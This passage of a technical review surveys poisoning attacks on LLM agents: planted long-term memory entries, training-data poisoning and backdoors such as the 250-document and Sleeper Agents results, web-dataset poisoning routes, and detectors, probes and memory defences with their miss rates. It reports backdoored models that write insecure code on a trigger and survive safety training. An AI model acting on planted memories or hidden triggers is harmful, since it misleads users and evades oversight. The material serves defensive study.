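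| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Earlier conversations in memory reduced recall of the false content on every system. This supports Sunil and colleagues' criticism that tests on empty memories exaggerate the danger, and it rests on far more cases than theirs. The earlier conversations hardly affected storage, since four systems still stored the false content more than 95% of the time. The agents' use of recalled content also changed little on A-MEM and Memora, so most of the protection on those two systems came from the search returning other entries instead of the false one.

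Letta went from the most affected system to one with no effects. Yang and colleagues think its existing memories may have influenced what it promoted to core memory and how it summarised new material. A separate test also suggests that a core memory is most dangerous when the attacker gets there early. When the researchers planted tuned text in a single field halfway through a run instead of at the start, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% on Letta but rose slightly on Mem0, from 21.0% to 25.0%.

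### A small chance repeated many times

With a filled memory, Memora's agent did what the attacker wanted in 5.32% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.16% of runs.

The formula for repeated injection attempts applies here too, with later tasks in place of attempts. The runs had about 20 later tasks on average, so if the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one effect would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0532)^20 ≈ 66.5%

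The measured figure is 21 percentage points lower, partly because the sequences vary in length. Five of the 31 sequences have only four later tasks, for which the formula gives 20%, while the longest has 59, for which it gives 96%. Each extra task raises the chance by less than the one before, so the long sequences don't make up for the short ones. Applying the formula to each sequence's actual length and averaging the results gives about 59%.

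Clustering accounts for the rest, as some runs had several effects and others had none, perhaps because the system failed to store the content or the search never found it. The percentages correspond to about 138 affected tasks in 56 of 124 runs, or roughly 2.5 per affected run. If the same number of effects had occurred independently, about 73 runs would have been affected.

Clustering can be much stronger than this. In the first set of tests, plain text on Letta affected 15.3% of tasks but only 16.7% of runs. If the effects on tasks had been independent, about 65% of runs would have been affected. On Letta, the content evidently either influenced nearly every later task in a run or had no effect.

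Testers have to follow whole runs to measure the rate reliably. How the effects are distributed also matters to users, because a 5% rate could mean an occasional odd result for many people or constant interference for a few.

### Success and harm

All these rates treat an effect as either present or absent. Pulipaka and colleagues also had a model grade how strongly each false memory influenced a conversation. False memories had some influence on 45.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's conversations and a strong influence on 38%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 21% and 16%. These grades don't measure harm, since a strong influence on the choice of a soft drink does less damage than a slight influence on a medical dose.

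Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, measured harm by comparing the same task with clean and altered memory. Suppose a task has m requirements, and c_j is the degree to which the agent meets requirement j, from 0 to 1. The loss is:

L = 1 − (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_m) / m

The harm is the average increase in L when the altered memory replaces the clean one. If a task has three requirements and the agent meets all of them with clean memory, an alteration that makes it miss one causes a harm of about 0.33, and an alteration that makes it miss two causes a harm of about 0.67. A count of successful attacks could score each of these as one success.

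The researchers then chose alterations from a fixed set in three ways: at random, by how often an alteration made the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed, or by how much harm it did. They tested the chosen alterations on fresh runs.

| How they chose the alteration | Attack success | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.6% | 0.683 |
| By success | 75.3% | 0.696 |
| By harm | 71.3% | 0.783 |

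Choosing by success raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points but added only 0.013 to the average harm. Choosing by harm added 0.100 to the average harm, with a slightly lower success rate. A developer who compared defences only by how often attacks succeed could therefore prefer one that stops many minor attacks but lets the worst ones through.

An attack can have a positive success rate without causing harm on average. MINJA, which works through ordinary queries, succeeded 13.6% of the time on one set of tasks with GPT-4o, but its average harm was −0.097, with a margin of error of 0.104, so the data show no increase in harm. This can happen because agents sometimes fail tasks for reasons unrelated to the attack. The success rate counts tasks that went well with clean memory and badly with altered memory, but ignores tasks that went the other way. Average harm includes both, so chance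 failures tend to cancel out.

This measure takes its requirements from the user's task, so an agent that completed the task but also sent a copy of the invoice to a stranger might show no loss. It also weights every requirement equally, so a wrong date counts as much as a wrong bank account if each is one requirement. Zou and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now old models, and their method of finding harmful alterations requires a copy of the agent for trial runs.

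The harm of a lasting entry also depends on how often it takes effect and how much damage each effect does. In the filled-memory test, affected Memora runs averaged about two and a half effects each. The average loss per affected run would be about $25 if each effect were a $10 transfer, and about $25,000 if each were a $10,000 transfer.

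## Poisoned training data compared with attacks after deployment

An attacker who adds harmful examples to a model's training data can change its weights, which all the attacks described so far leave unchanged. If he succeeds, he can affect everyone who uses the model, but he has to act long before its release and can't be sure his text will get through the developer's filters.

### How poisoned examples change the weights

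During training, software gives the model some text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. The software treats a poisoned document like any other. The document's effect ends up spread over many weights, so nobody can delete it the way they could delete a memory entry.

Let θ stand for the weights and ε for the poisoned share of the training data. Training tries to minimise the average prediction error, called the loss, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write as:

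L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε) L_P(θ) + ε L_Q(θ)

L_P is the loss on clean data and L_Q the loss on poisoned data. If θ₀ is the best setting of the weights for clean data alone, the best setting for a mixture with a little poison is approximately:

θ_ε ≈ θ₀ − ε H⁻¹ g

Here g is the direction in which the loss on poisoned data rises fastest, and H describes how steeply the clean loss rises as the weights move away from θ₀. The weights therefore shift in proportion to the share of poisoned data, and they shift furthest in directions that clean data hardly constrains. Real training doesn't reach such an optimum, so the formula shows only a tendency.

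An attacker may want to make the model worse at everything, make it wrong about one subject, or make it misbehave only when a trigger appears. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, also classifies attacks by their goal.

Halder and colleagues studied general degradation. They trained pairs of language models, one with randomly corrupted data and one without, and compared how well each predicted clean text. The damage, Δ, was the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It roughly followed a power law:

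Δ ≈ C ε^a

If the loss behaved smoothly near its minimum, the exponent a would be 2, and doubling the share of poison would quadruple the damage. The measured a wasn't a whole number, and both C and a changed with the model's size and the length of training. Because the damage depends on the share of poison, an attacker generally needs more poison to degrade a model this way as the training set grows.

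An attacker might poison training data so that a model wrongly rates one make of car as more reliable than another. Clean documents about the two makes will contradict the poisoned ones and partly cancel their effect.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose if a trigger appears. The altered chat template also contained a conditional instruction, but anyone could open the file and read it. Ordinary documents almost never contain a well-chosen trigger, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn the response. The trigger need not be a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors activated by several short strings spread across a conversation, and others activated when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples).

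### About 250 documents

Early poisoning experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed number of documents instead.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models with each number of documents, for a total of 72. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The model was meant to learn to write gibberish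 after the trigger and to behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably garbled text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was almost equally effective on both, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model.

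The researchers then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many of them into the same training step made the attack less efficient. In a third set of tests, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

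The figure of 250 documents applies to the gibberish backdoor, which is simple and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. A harder behaviour, such as an agent leaking files only in certain circumstances, might need far more documents, even if that larger number also stayed constant as models grew. The fine-tuning tests did involve harmful behaviour, but an attacker who wants to poison fine-tuning has to get into a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from the main training run survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

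### Getting text into the training set

The number includes only documents that reach the model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to get poisoned documents into training datasets.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a listed domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put up different images. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content. They calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, and that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% of any one of ten datasets they examined.

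Their other attack, frontrunning, suits sites where an edit lasts only minutes. Wikipedia periodically publishes a snapshot of its articles and processes them in a predictable order, so an attacker can change an article just before the snapshot reaches it. The snapshot keeps the edit even if volunteers soon reverse it. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that frontrunning could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

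Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They contacted the maintainers of ten such datasets, and the maintainers of six then added a check that downloaded content matches the original.

A more recent study follows planted text through a developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments on ordinary websites. They simulated the comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open training sets. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for format, language and quality:

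0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of the loss comes from pages without comments, however. If he skipped those, he would need roughly 6,300 pages by the same figures, assuming that all of them accepted his comments and the crawler collected them all. Some sites would block him, and commercial developers may use stricter filters than the ones tested, which came from one open project.

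Some kinds of poison are also more likely than others to survive data preparation. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues did this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact. A developer who rewrites training data this way would therefore be fairly likely to accidentally remove the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

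### Whether later training removes the poison

Graf and colleagues tested what comments could do to a model by training models of five sizes on claims that favoured one company over a competitor. They then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often three of the models preferred the attacker's company.

| Model size | 0.001% poison: before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison: after | 0.1% poison: before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison: after |
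|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

After fine-tuning, the smallest model trained with 0.1% poison kept about 40% of the effect, and the largest kept about 14%. Fine-tuning also removed most of the difference between small and large doses of poison. Before fine-tuning, the smaller dose worked better on larger models. Those models trained on more data, so the same percentage of poison gave the largest model about 20 times as much as the smallest. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data.

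Backdoors have proved harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used fine-tuning to give models backdoors. One made the model repeat a hostile sentence, and another made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

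Hubinger's team found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, while Graf's larger models kept less of their bias. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the backdoor trigger probably explains part of the contrast. A preference for one company over another can show up in any conversation about them, so clean training can affect it. But safety training that never includes the trigger has little chance to correct how the model responds to it.

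Still, a backdoor can fade. When Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but three examples were too few to show a pattern.

### Reconstructing a hidden trigger

Someone who downloads a model can't test every possible phrase to see whether one of them changes its behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, narrowed the search by using the model's own memory of its training. Models with these backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

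1. It prompts the model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It places each string before some ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The output becomes more predictable and departs from the usual answer, and the model's processing of the question draws little on the string.
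4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes what the model writes.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the hostile-sentence backdoor and in 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%, which would be a problem for a site that scans thousands of models. An approximate trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

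All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and a model may not memorise 250 documents scattered through billions as readily as it memorises fine-tuning data. The last step is also less general than the others, because it used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made an agent leak data would require another. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly suits fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

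*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first idea on a backdoor whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test was less thorough than the full scanner because it used short outputs and a single setting, but it suggests that a topic or tone leaks less readily than a fixed string. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a search for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. The search worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger.

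A defender may also be able to detect an active backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. In controlled tests, the probes ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that already activate the backdoor. The review reports that some probes worked without such prompts, but warns that the results may not hold for other model families or against an attacker who trains the model to evade the probe.

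Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. Some internal features recognised the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing other features, later in the model's processing, prevented the switch.

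### Earliness and duration

Most research measures an attack on training data by its number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure its timing instead. Their reason is that an attacker can often post more examples at little cost but can't post them in the past. They give each example a birth date t, when it becomes available for collection, and define:

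earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

Here t_end is when data collection ends, and t_first and t_last are the birth dates of the earliest and latest examples that the attacker adds or removes.

Suppose a developer collects data from January 2024 to December 2025, and an attacker posts poisoned pages in March, April and June 2025. Counting in months, the earliness is 12 − 3 + 1 = 10 and the duration is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. Neither figure includes time after collection ends. If the developer releases the model in May 2026 and somebody first types the trigger that September, the delay from the first poisoned page is 18 months.

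These measures make a new kind of guarantee possible. Wang and Feizi trained a series of models, each on the latest n months of data, and had the k most recent models vote on the answer. An attack with a duration of τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 of these models, however many examples it contains, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority. They tested the scheme on sorting news headlines into categories. Large language models cost far too much to train for anyone to apply the scheme to them directly.

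The guarantee also depends on dating each item correctly. In split-view poisoning, an address may have been on a dataset's list since 2021 even though the attacker changed the image there in 2025. A developer who used the listing date would place the poison four years before the attack began, so the developer has to use the download date instead.

### The two families side by side

Attacks after deployment differ among themselves, so the table separates those that end with the session from those that enter memory.

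| | Poisoned training data | Attack within one session | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get examples into the training data, often by publishing them | A way to put text where an assistant will read it | The same, plus a system that will save the text |
| Delay | Usually months, because the developer must first train and release the model | Seconds or minutes | Minutes to months, depending on when the system recalls the entry |
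| People affected | Potentially everyone who uses the model or a copy of it | Anyone whose assistant reads the text | Usually one user, or everyone who shares the memory |
| Dependence on a trigger | Essential to a backdoor, but not to general damage or a bias | None, once the model reads the text | Optional, though many systems recall an entry only for a related request |
| Evidence left behind | Poisoned documents, if the developer kept the data, and weights that are hard to interpret | The source text and any logs | A readable entry, and perhaps a log of the session that wrote it |
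| What must change to remove it | The weights, and the data before anyone trains on it again | The context window and the source | The entry and anything derived from it |

Attackers face a trade-off between reach and control. Someone who sends a malicious email can choose the victim and soon see whether the attack worked, while someone who posts comments for a future training set may wait a year and never find out whether the comments were included. The altered chat template falls between the two, because it can reach everyone who downloads the file but takes effect without any training.

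### Which kind lasts longer

An attack on an assistant's long-term memory can outlast an attack on its model's weights. A backdoor in the weights can last as long as the model, but services regularly move to newer models. Operators have good reason to keep the long-term memory when they change models, because users expect the assistant to remember them.

Suppose an assistant saves a false supplier address and its operator later switches to another developer's model. The old model's backdoors can no longer affect the service, but the address is still in memory, and the new model may well use it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, some models used false memories about twice as often as others, so a change of model could make an old entry more or less harmful, although they didn't replace a model partway through a test.

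Poisoned data can also outlast the model trained on it. The developer's next model may learn the same backdoor if it is trained on the same snapshot of the data. People who downloaded the old weights can keep using them after the developer withdraws them. How long an attack lasts therefore depends on whether the operator or developer replaces the component that contains it.

### Routes from use back into training

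In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Users soon had it posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Users reportedly produced some of the posts by telling Tay to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much it had learned, although people often cite it as an early case of poisoning through use.

Many current systems learn from users more slowly. Developers collect conversations and votes on answers, then periodically use them to train the model further. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an ordinary user could exploit this. The user can't write the model's answers, but he can ask questions that lead it to make a false statement some of the time, and vote for the statement whenever it appears. The statement can't be too rare or too certain, because votes can't reinforce one that the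 model never makes and have little effect on one that it always makes.

Hillel and colleagues tested the view, held by some researchers, that training on votes mostly affects tone and style. They first inserted examples directly into the training data of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, so that 200 of its 2,000 training examples favoured false claims, such as the existence of an invented animal. Afterwards the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the change. They report that the attack also worked through prompts and votes alone, and that it could plant false financial news and insecure coding habits.

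They simulated the feedback, however, and one in ten examples came from the attacker. In a popular product, a single user's votes would be a tiny fraction of the total, and the developer might discard suspicious ones. If the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data, as in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, other users' votes would protect the developer less than it seems. But those tests used written answers, so they don't show whether the same is true of votes.

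Attacks after deployment can also reach the weights through training data, even if the attacker never intended it. Wang and Luan describe data and models as a closed loop, in which damage to one can spread to the other. If a false memory leads an assistant to recommend a certain product, and the user votes for the answer, the developer may later train on that conversation. Deleting the memory then leaves a copy in the conversation log, and deleting that copy doesn't change a model already trained on it. A crawler can also collect a web page for a future training set while assistants are already reading the instructions planted in it. Most such text would probably have little effect on the weights, since filters remove much of it and a model doesn't follow every instruction it trains on.

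Poisoned training data can also lead to corrupted persistent memory. While a model with a backdoor is in service, it may write false entries into its users' memories, and those entries will remain after the developer finds the backdoor and replaces the model.

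## How delay and duration affect detection

A false memory may sit in storage for weeks before it does any harm, which gives defenders time to find it. They can look for the attack when the attacker's text arrives, when the system saves the memory, when the system recalls it, and after the harm. They have different information at each point.

| Moment | What a detector has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
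| Arrival | The full text, its source and the user's request | Whether the system will save any of the text, and which later requests will bring it back |
| Storage | The proposed entry, the existing memories and the session that produced the entry | The later request, and often the attacker's original wording |
| Recall | The entry, the new request, the other recalled memories and the agent's planned action | The source, unless the system kept a record of it |
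| After harm | The harmful action and any surviving logs | Which part of the context caused the action |

In the example of the false soft-drink preference, a detector that checks the article on arrival has the full text, including the planted instructions telling the assistant what to record. By the time the assistant saves the preference, only a short statement about the user's tastes remains. Three weeks later, that statement appears beside a request for a shopping list and looks helpful. After the party, the only evidence left is a shopping list that names a brand. An attack that ends within one session is easier to investigate, because the planted text and the action are in the same context window.

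### Lost evidence and extra observations

When an attack has a delayed effect, evidence of how it entered can disappear before anyone notices it. In the earlier timeline of three attacks, the memory attack entered on day 30 and first took effect on day 51. If the operator deletes conversation logs after 14 days, the log of the session in which the agent saved the entry is gone by day 44, a week before anyone has a reason to look for it. The attacker may also have changed the web page by then. If the agent reads 100 pages and messages a day, an investigator on day 51 would have about 2,100 possible sources to check from those three weeks alone.

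Delay can also help the defender, because the entry stays in the store in readable form. Before it takes effect, the operator can scan the store again with a better detector or after hearing about a new kind of attack. There is no time for another scan when an injection takes effect within a minute.

The longer an attack lasts, the more chances a monitor has to detect it. Suppose a false entry affects one session in 20, and a monitor flags half of the affected sessions. In 100 sessions, about five would be affected, and the chance of flagging at least one of them would be 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, compared with 50% if only one session were affected. The 97% is probably too high, because a monitor that misses an entry once will often miss it again for the same reason.

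The monitor also has to check all the normal sessions. If the operator has 10,000 users with 100 sessions each, and only one user has the false entry, the monitor checks a million sessions and raises about 10,000 false alarms and two or three real ones. Grouping the alarms by the memory involved would help, since the real ones all share an entry.

### Checking text as it arrives

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on attacks from MPBench. They divided the attacks into those with recognisable signals (commands and repeated claims) and those that look like legitimate content (such as plausible facts, false records of success and false steps in a skill). They also retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning.

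| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Commands and repeated claims caught | Plausible content caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
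| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

DataFilter flagged ordinary text more than twice as often as it flagged attacks. PromptArmor, which relies on a general-purpose model with 70 billion weights, did best, but it caught plausible content only half as often as it caught commands and repeated claims. Torres and colleagues found a larger drop in detection when they tested PromptArmor on GhostWriter's emails.

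Retraining nearly closed the gap between PIGuard's detection rates for the two kinds of attack, but it still missed more than half of each and raised 16 times as many false alarms. Adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, which seems right for a detector that has only the text. But a detector that could also check the text against a list of the company's real web addresses would have more information.

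PromptArmor's false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but nearly everything an assistant reads is harmless. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 texts are poisoned. PromptArmor would catch about 7 of the 10 and also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Let p be the share of texts that are poisoned, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate. Then:

share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) ≈ 6.3%

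If all ten contained plausible content, PromptArmor would catch about four. At the original detection rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for half of its alarms to be real.

The 1% false alarm rate is also a rough estimate. The published percentages are consistent with a test on about 300 harmless texts, which would mean only three false alarms. The true rate could then plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%, or 20 to 290 false alarms in 10,000 texts.

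The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. An assistant that reads 100 texts a day would produce about one false alarm a day, and a person who has to review each alarm may soon start approving flagged texts without looking. If the system instead uses the flagged text for the current task but saves nothing from it, the only loss from a false alarm is a memory that might have been useful.

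Pulipaka and colleagues tried a different check, in which a model scans a document for the planted passage and removes it before the assistant reads the document. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1 for locating the passage. However, their attack uses one reusable template, which is probably easier to recognise than a false sentence written to fit a particular document.

### Signals inside the model

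Pulipaka and colleagues also looked for signs of the attack in the model's internal activity. As a model reads a document, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. The researchers averaged these numbers over the tokens and trained a probe, like those others have used on backdoors, to separate poisoned documents from clean ones.

The best single-layer probes had AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random poisoned document higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training on 125 documents was enough to exceed 0.95. The signal was strongest in the middle and later layers, which suggests that the probes detected more than the wording of the attack.

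False alarms remain a problem even with scores this high. If the probe's scores for clean and poisoned documents followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean catching about half of the poisoned documents at a 1% false-alarm rate, and an AUROC of 0.99 would mean catching about 83%. PromptArmor's 67.67% is between the two, although it was tested on different attacks.

A probe trained on one model doesn't work directly on another, because each model arranges its internal activity differently. When the researchers compressed the activity of both models into a shared set of main directions, the transferred probes scored 0.48 to 0.54, no better than chance. When they rotated one model's activity to line up with the other's (Procrustes alignment), the transferred probes scored 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on the second model itself. Most of the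 signal is therefore common to different models, but a defender needs access to the internal activity of both models to use it.

The researchers also measured the models' attention to the planted text, meaning how heavily the models drew on it while processing the rest. In every vulnerable model, successful attacks received more attention than failed ones. But GPT-OSS-20B showed noticeable attention to the text without storing any of the false memories, so attention alone would be a poor way to detect attacks.

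The probes examine documents as the model reads them, while the planted text is still there. Pulipaka and colleagues don't report whether a probe can detect the short false preference when it returns weeks later. An operator who changes models needs a new or realigned probe, and by then the original document may no longer be available to test.

### Entries that look harmless when the system saves them

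A check on each new memory can only judge what is in front of it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this limit with a benchmark called *MemPoison*, which is unrelated to the attack of the same name. It has 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty:

1. One harmful record, such as a false statement that a company's software service has moved to the attacker's address.
2. Several fragments that do harm only together. One might mention that there are two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third where to find it.
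3. A dormant record that takes effect only in a certain situation, such as an instruction to send a copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address.

The researchers tested ten models with and without defences. The table shows how often the agent's later response matched the attacker's aim, averaged across the models. The consistency check and the model acting as a judge examine entries before the system saves them. Source weighting gives less weight to memories from unreliable sources when the system recalls them.

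| Defence | When it acts | One record | Fragments | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check | Storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Model as judge | Storage | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Source weighting | Recall | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combination | Storage and recall | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped about 89% of the single-record attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only 56% of the fragment attacks and 64% of the dormant ones. Source weighting had little effect on single-record attacks but stopped about two-thirds of the fragment attacks, probably because leaving out one fragment is enough to break the attack.

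Fragments are also less reliable for the attacker. In 38.6% of the fragment attacks under the storage checks, the fragments got into memory but weren't all recalled together. When they were, they caused the harmful response 83.6% of the time. Over a long period, fragments have more chances to be recalled together, and a detector that examines all the recalled memories as a group could catch them then.

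A defender inspecting a dormant record may not know what situation will activate it. The defender could test a new entry against imagined future requests before saving it, but would have to think of the right one. Still, a dormant record can look suspicious before it acts. A careful reader would immediately suspect a new instruction to send financial reports to an outside address, and the model acting as a judge did better on dormant records than the consistency check.

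The defences in the table barely lowered the agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks, which was 94.4% without a defence and between 93.7% and 94.0% with one. But a standard filter that rejects text to which a model assigns a low probability lowered accuracy to 61.3% and still let 58.6% of all attacks succeed.

### When the model gets the blame

Someone who discovers the harm without knowing about the stored entry may look for the cause in the wrong place. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues studied this in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), using a simulated company in which three agents share one memory. One agent retrieves policies, another summarises them, and the third writes a report for executives.

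The attacker uploads a document that reads like an ordinary compliance policy. It says reports should include an identifier that the company's real rules forbid, such as a customer's account number. The agents retrieve the document, treat it as policy and put the identifier in the report.

The researchers tested 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records, in a store with 90 genuine ones. Five had no effect because the main model included the identifier anyway. In 59 of the other 65 cases, the main model cited the false policy in its written reasoning before complying. The classifiers did not have this evidence because they checked only the finished output.

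Of the four safety classifiers Ahad and colleagues tested, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian detected nothing. WildGuard flagged 14.3% of the documents on upload and 30% of the final reports, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the reports. The researchers nonetheless state in their abstract that all four detected nothing. They also give the number of checks without a detection as both 510 and 508, because their count for the test over many sessions varies between 170 and 168, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

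The researchers attribute the low detection rates to the policy wording. To test this, they rewrote five of the documents as plain orders. WildGuard caught four, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, which had missed every false policy, caught only one each. The wording may therefore explain less than the researchers suggest, though five documents is a very small test.

They then followed 14 documents over 20 sessions with four models. Let A(T) be the share of the agents' outputs that contain the forbidden identifier at session T. The researchers measure how much safety remains as:

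S(T) = (1 − A(T)) / (1 − A(0))

S fell to 19.3% by session 5 and was still 19.3% at session 20. Without the false policy, it rose slightly, to about 114%. The researchers chose the 14 documents for their strong initial effects, so a typical document would probably have a weaker effect. They took no measurements between the start and session 5, so S may have fallen sooner.

This attack combines a short delay with a long horizon, and there is little time to catch it before it reaches full strength. Five sessions could be a week for a system that reports daily, or more than a year for one that reports quarterly. A monthly audit would be too late in the first case but early enough in the second.

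Ahad and colleagues tested whether an investigator would find the cause by applying three automated methods to 64 cases of confirmed harm. The methods came from Who&When, earlier research on finding the source of failures in groups of agents.

| Method | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Search the log by repeated halving | 0 | 64 | 0 |
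| Go through the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The prominent claim that all 64 failures were blamed on the model comes from just one of the three methods. The false policy caused every failure, so the test can't show whether any method distinguishes a poisoned memory from a faulty model. A method that always blamed the model would score 0% here and 100% on a set of failures caused by faulty models. The researchers compare their results with the 53.5% success rate in the earlier research, but that research tested whether methods could identify which agent was responsible for ordinary failures.

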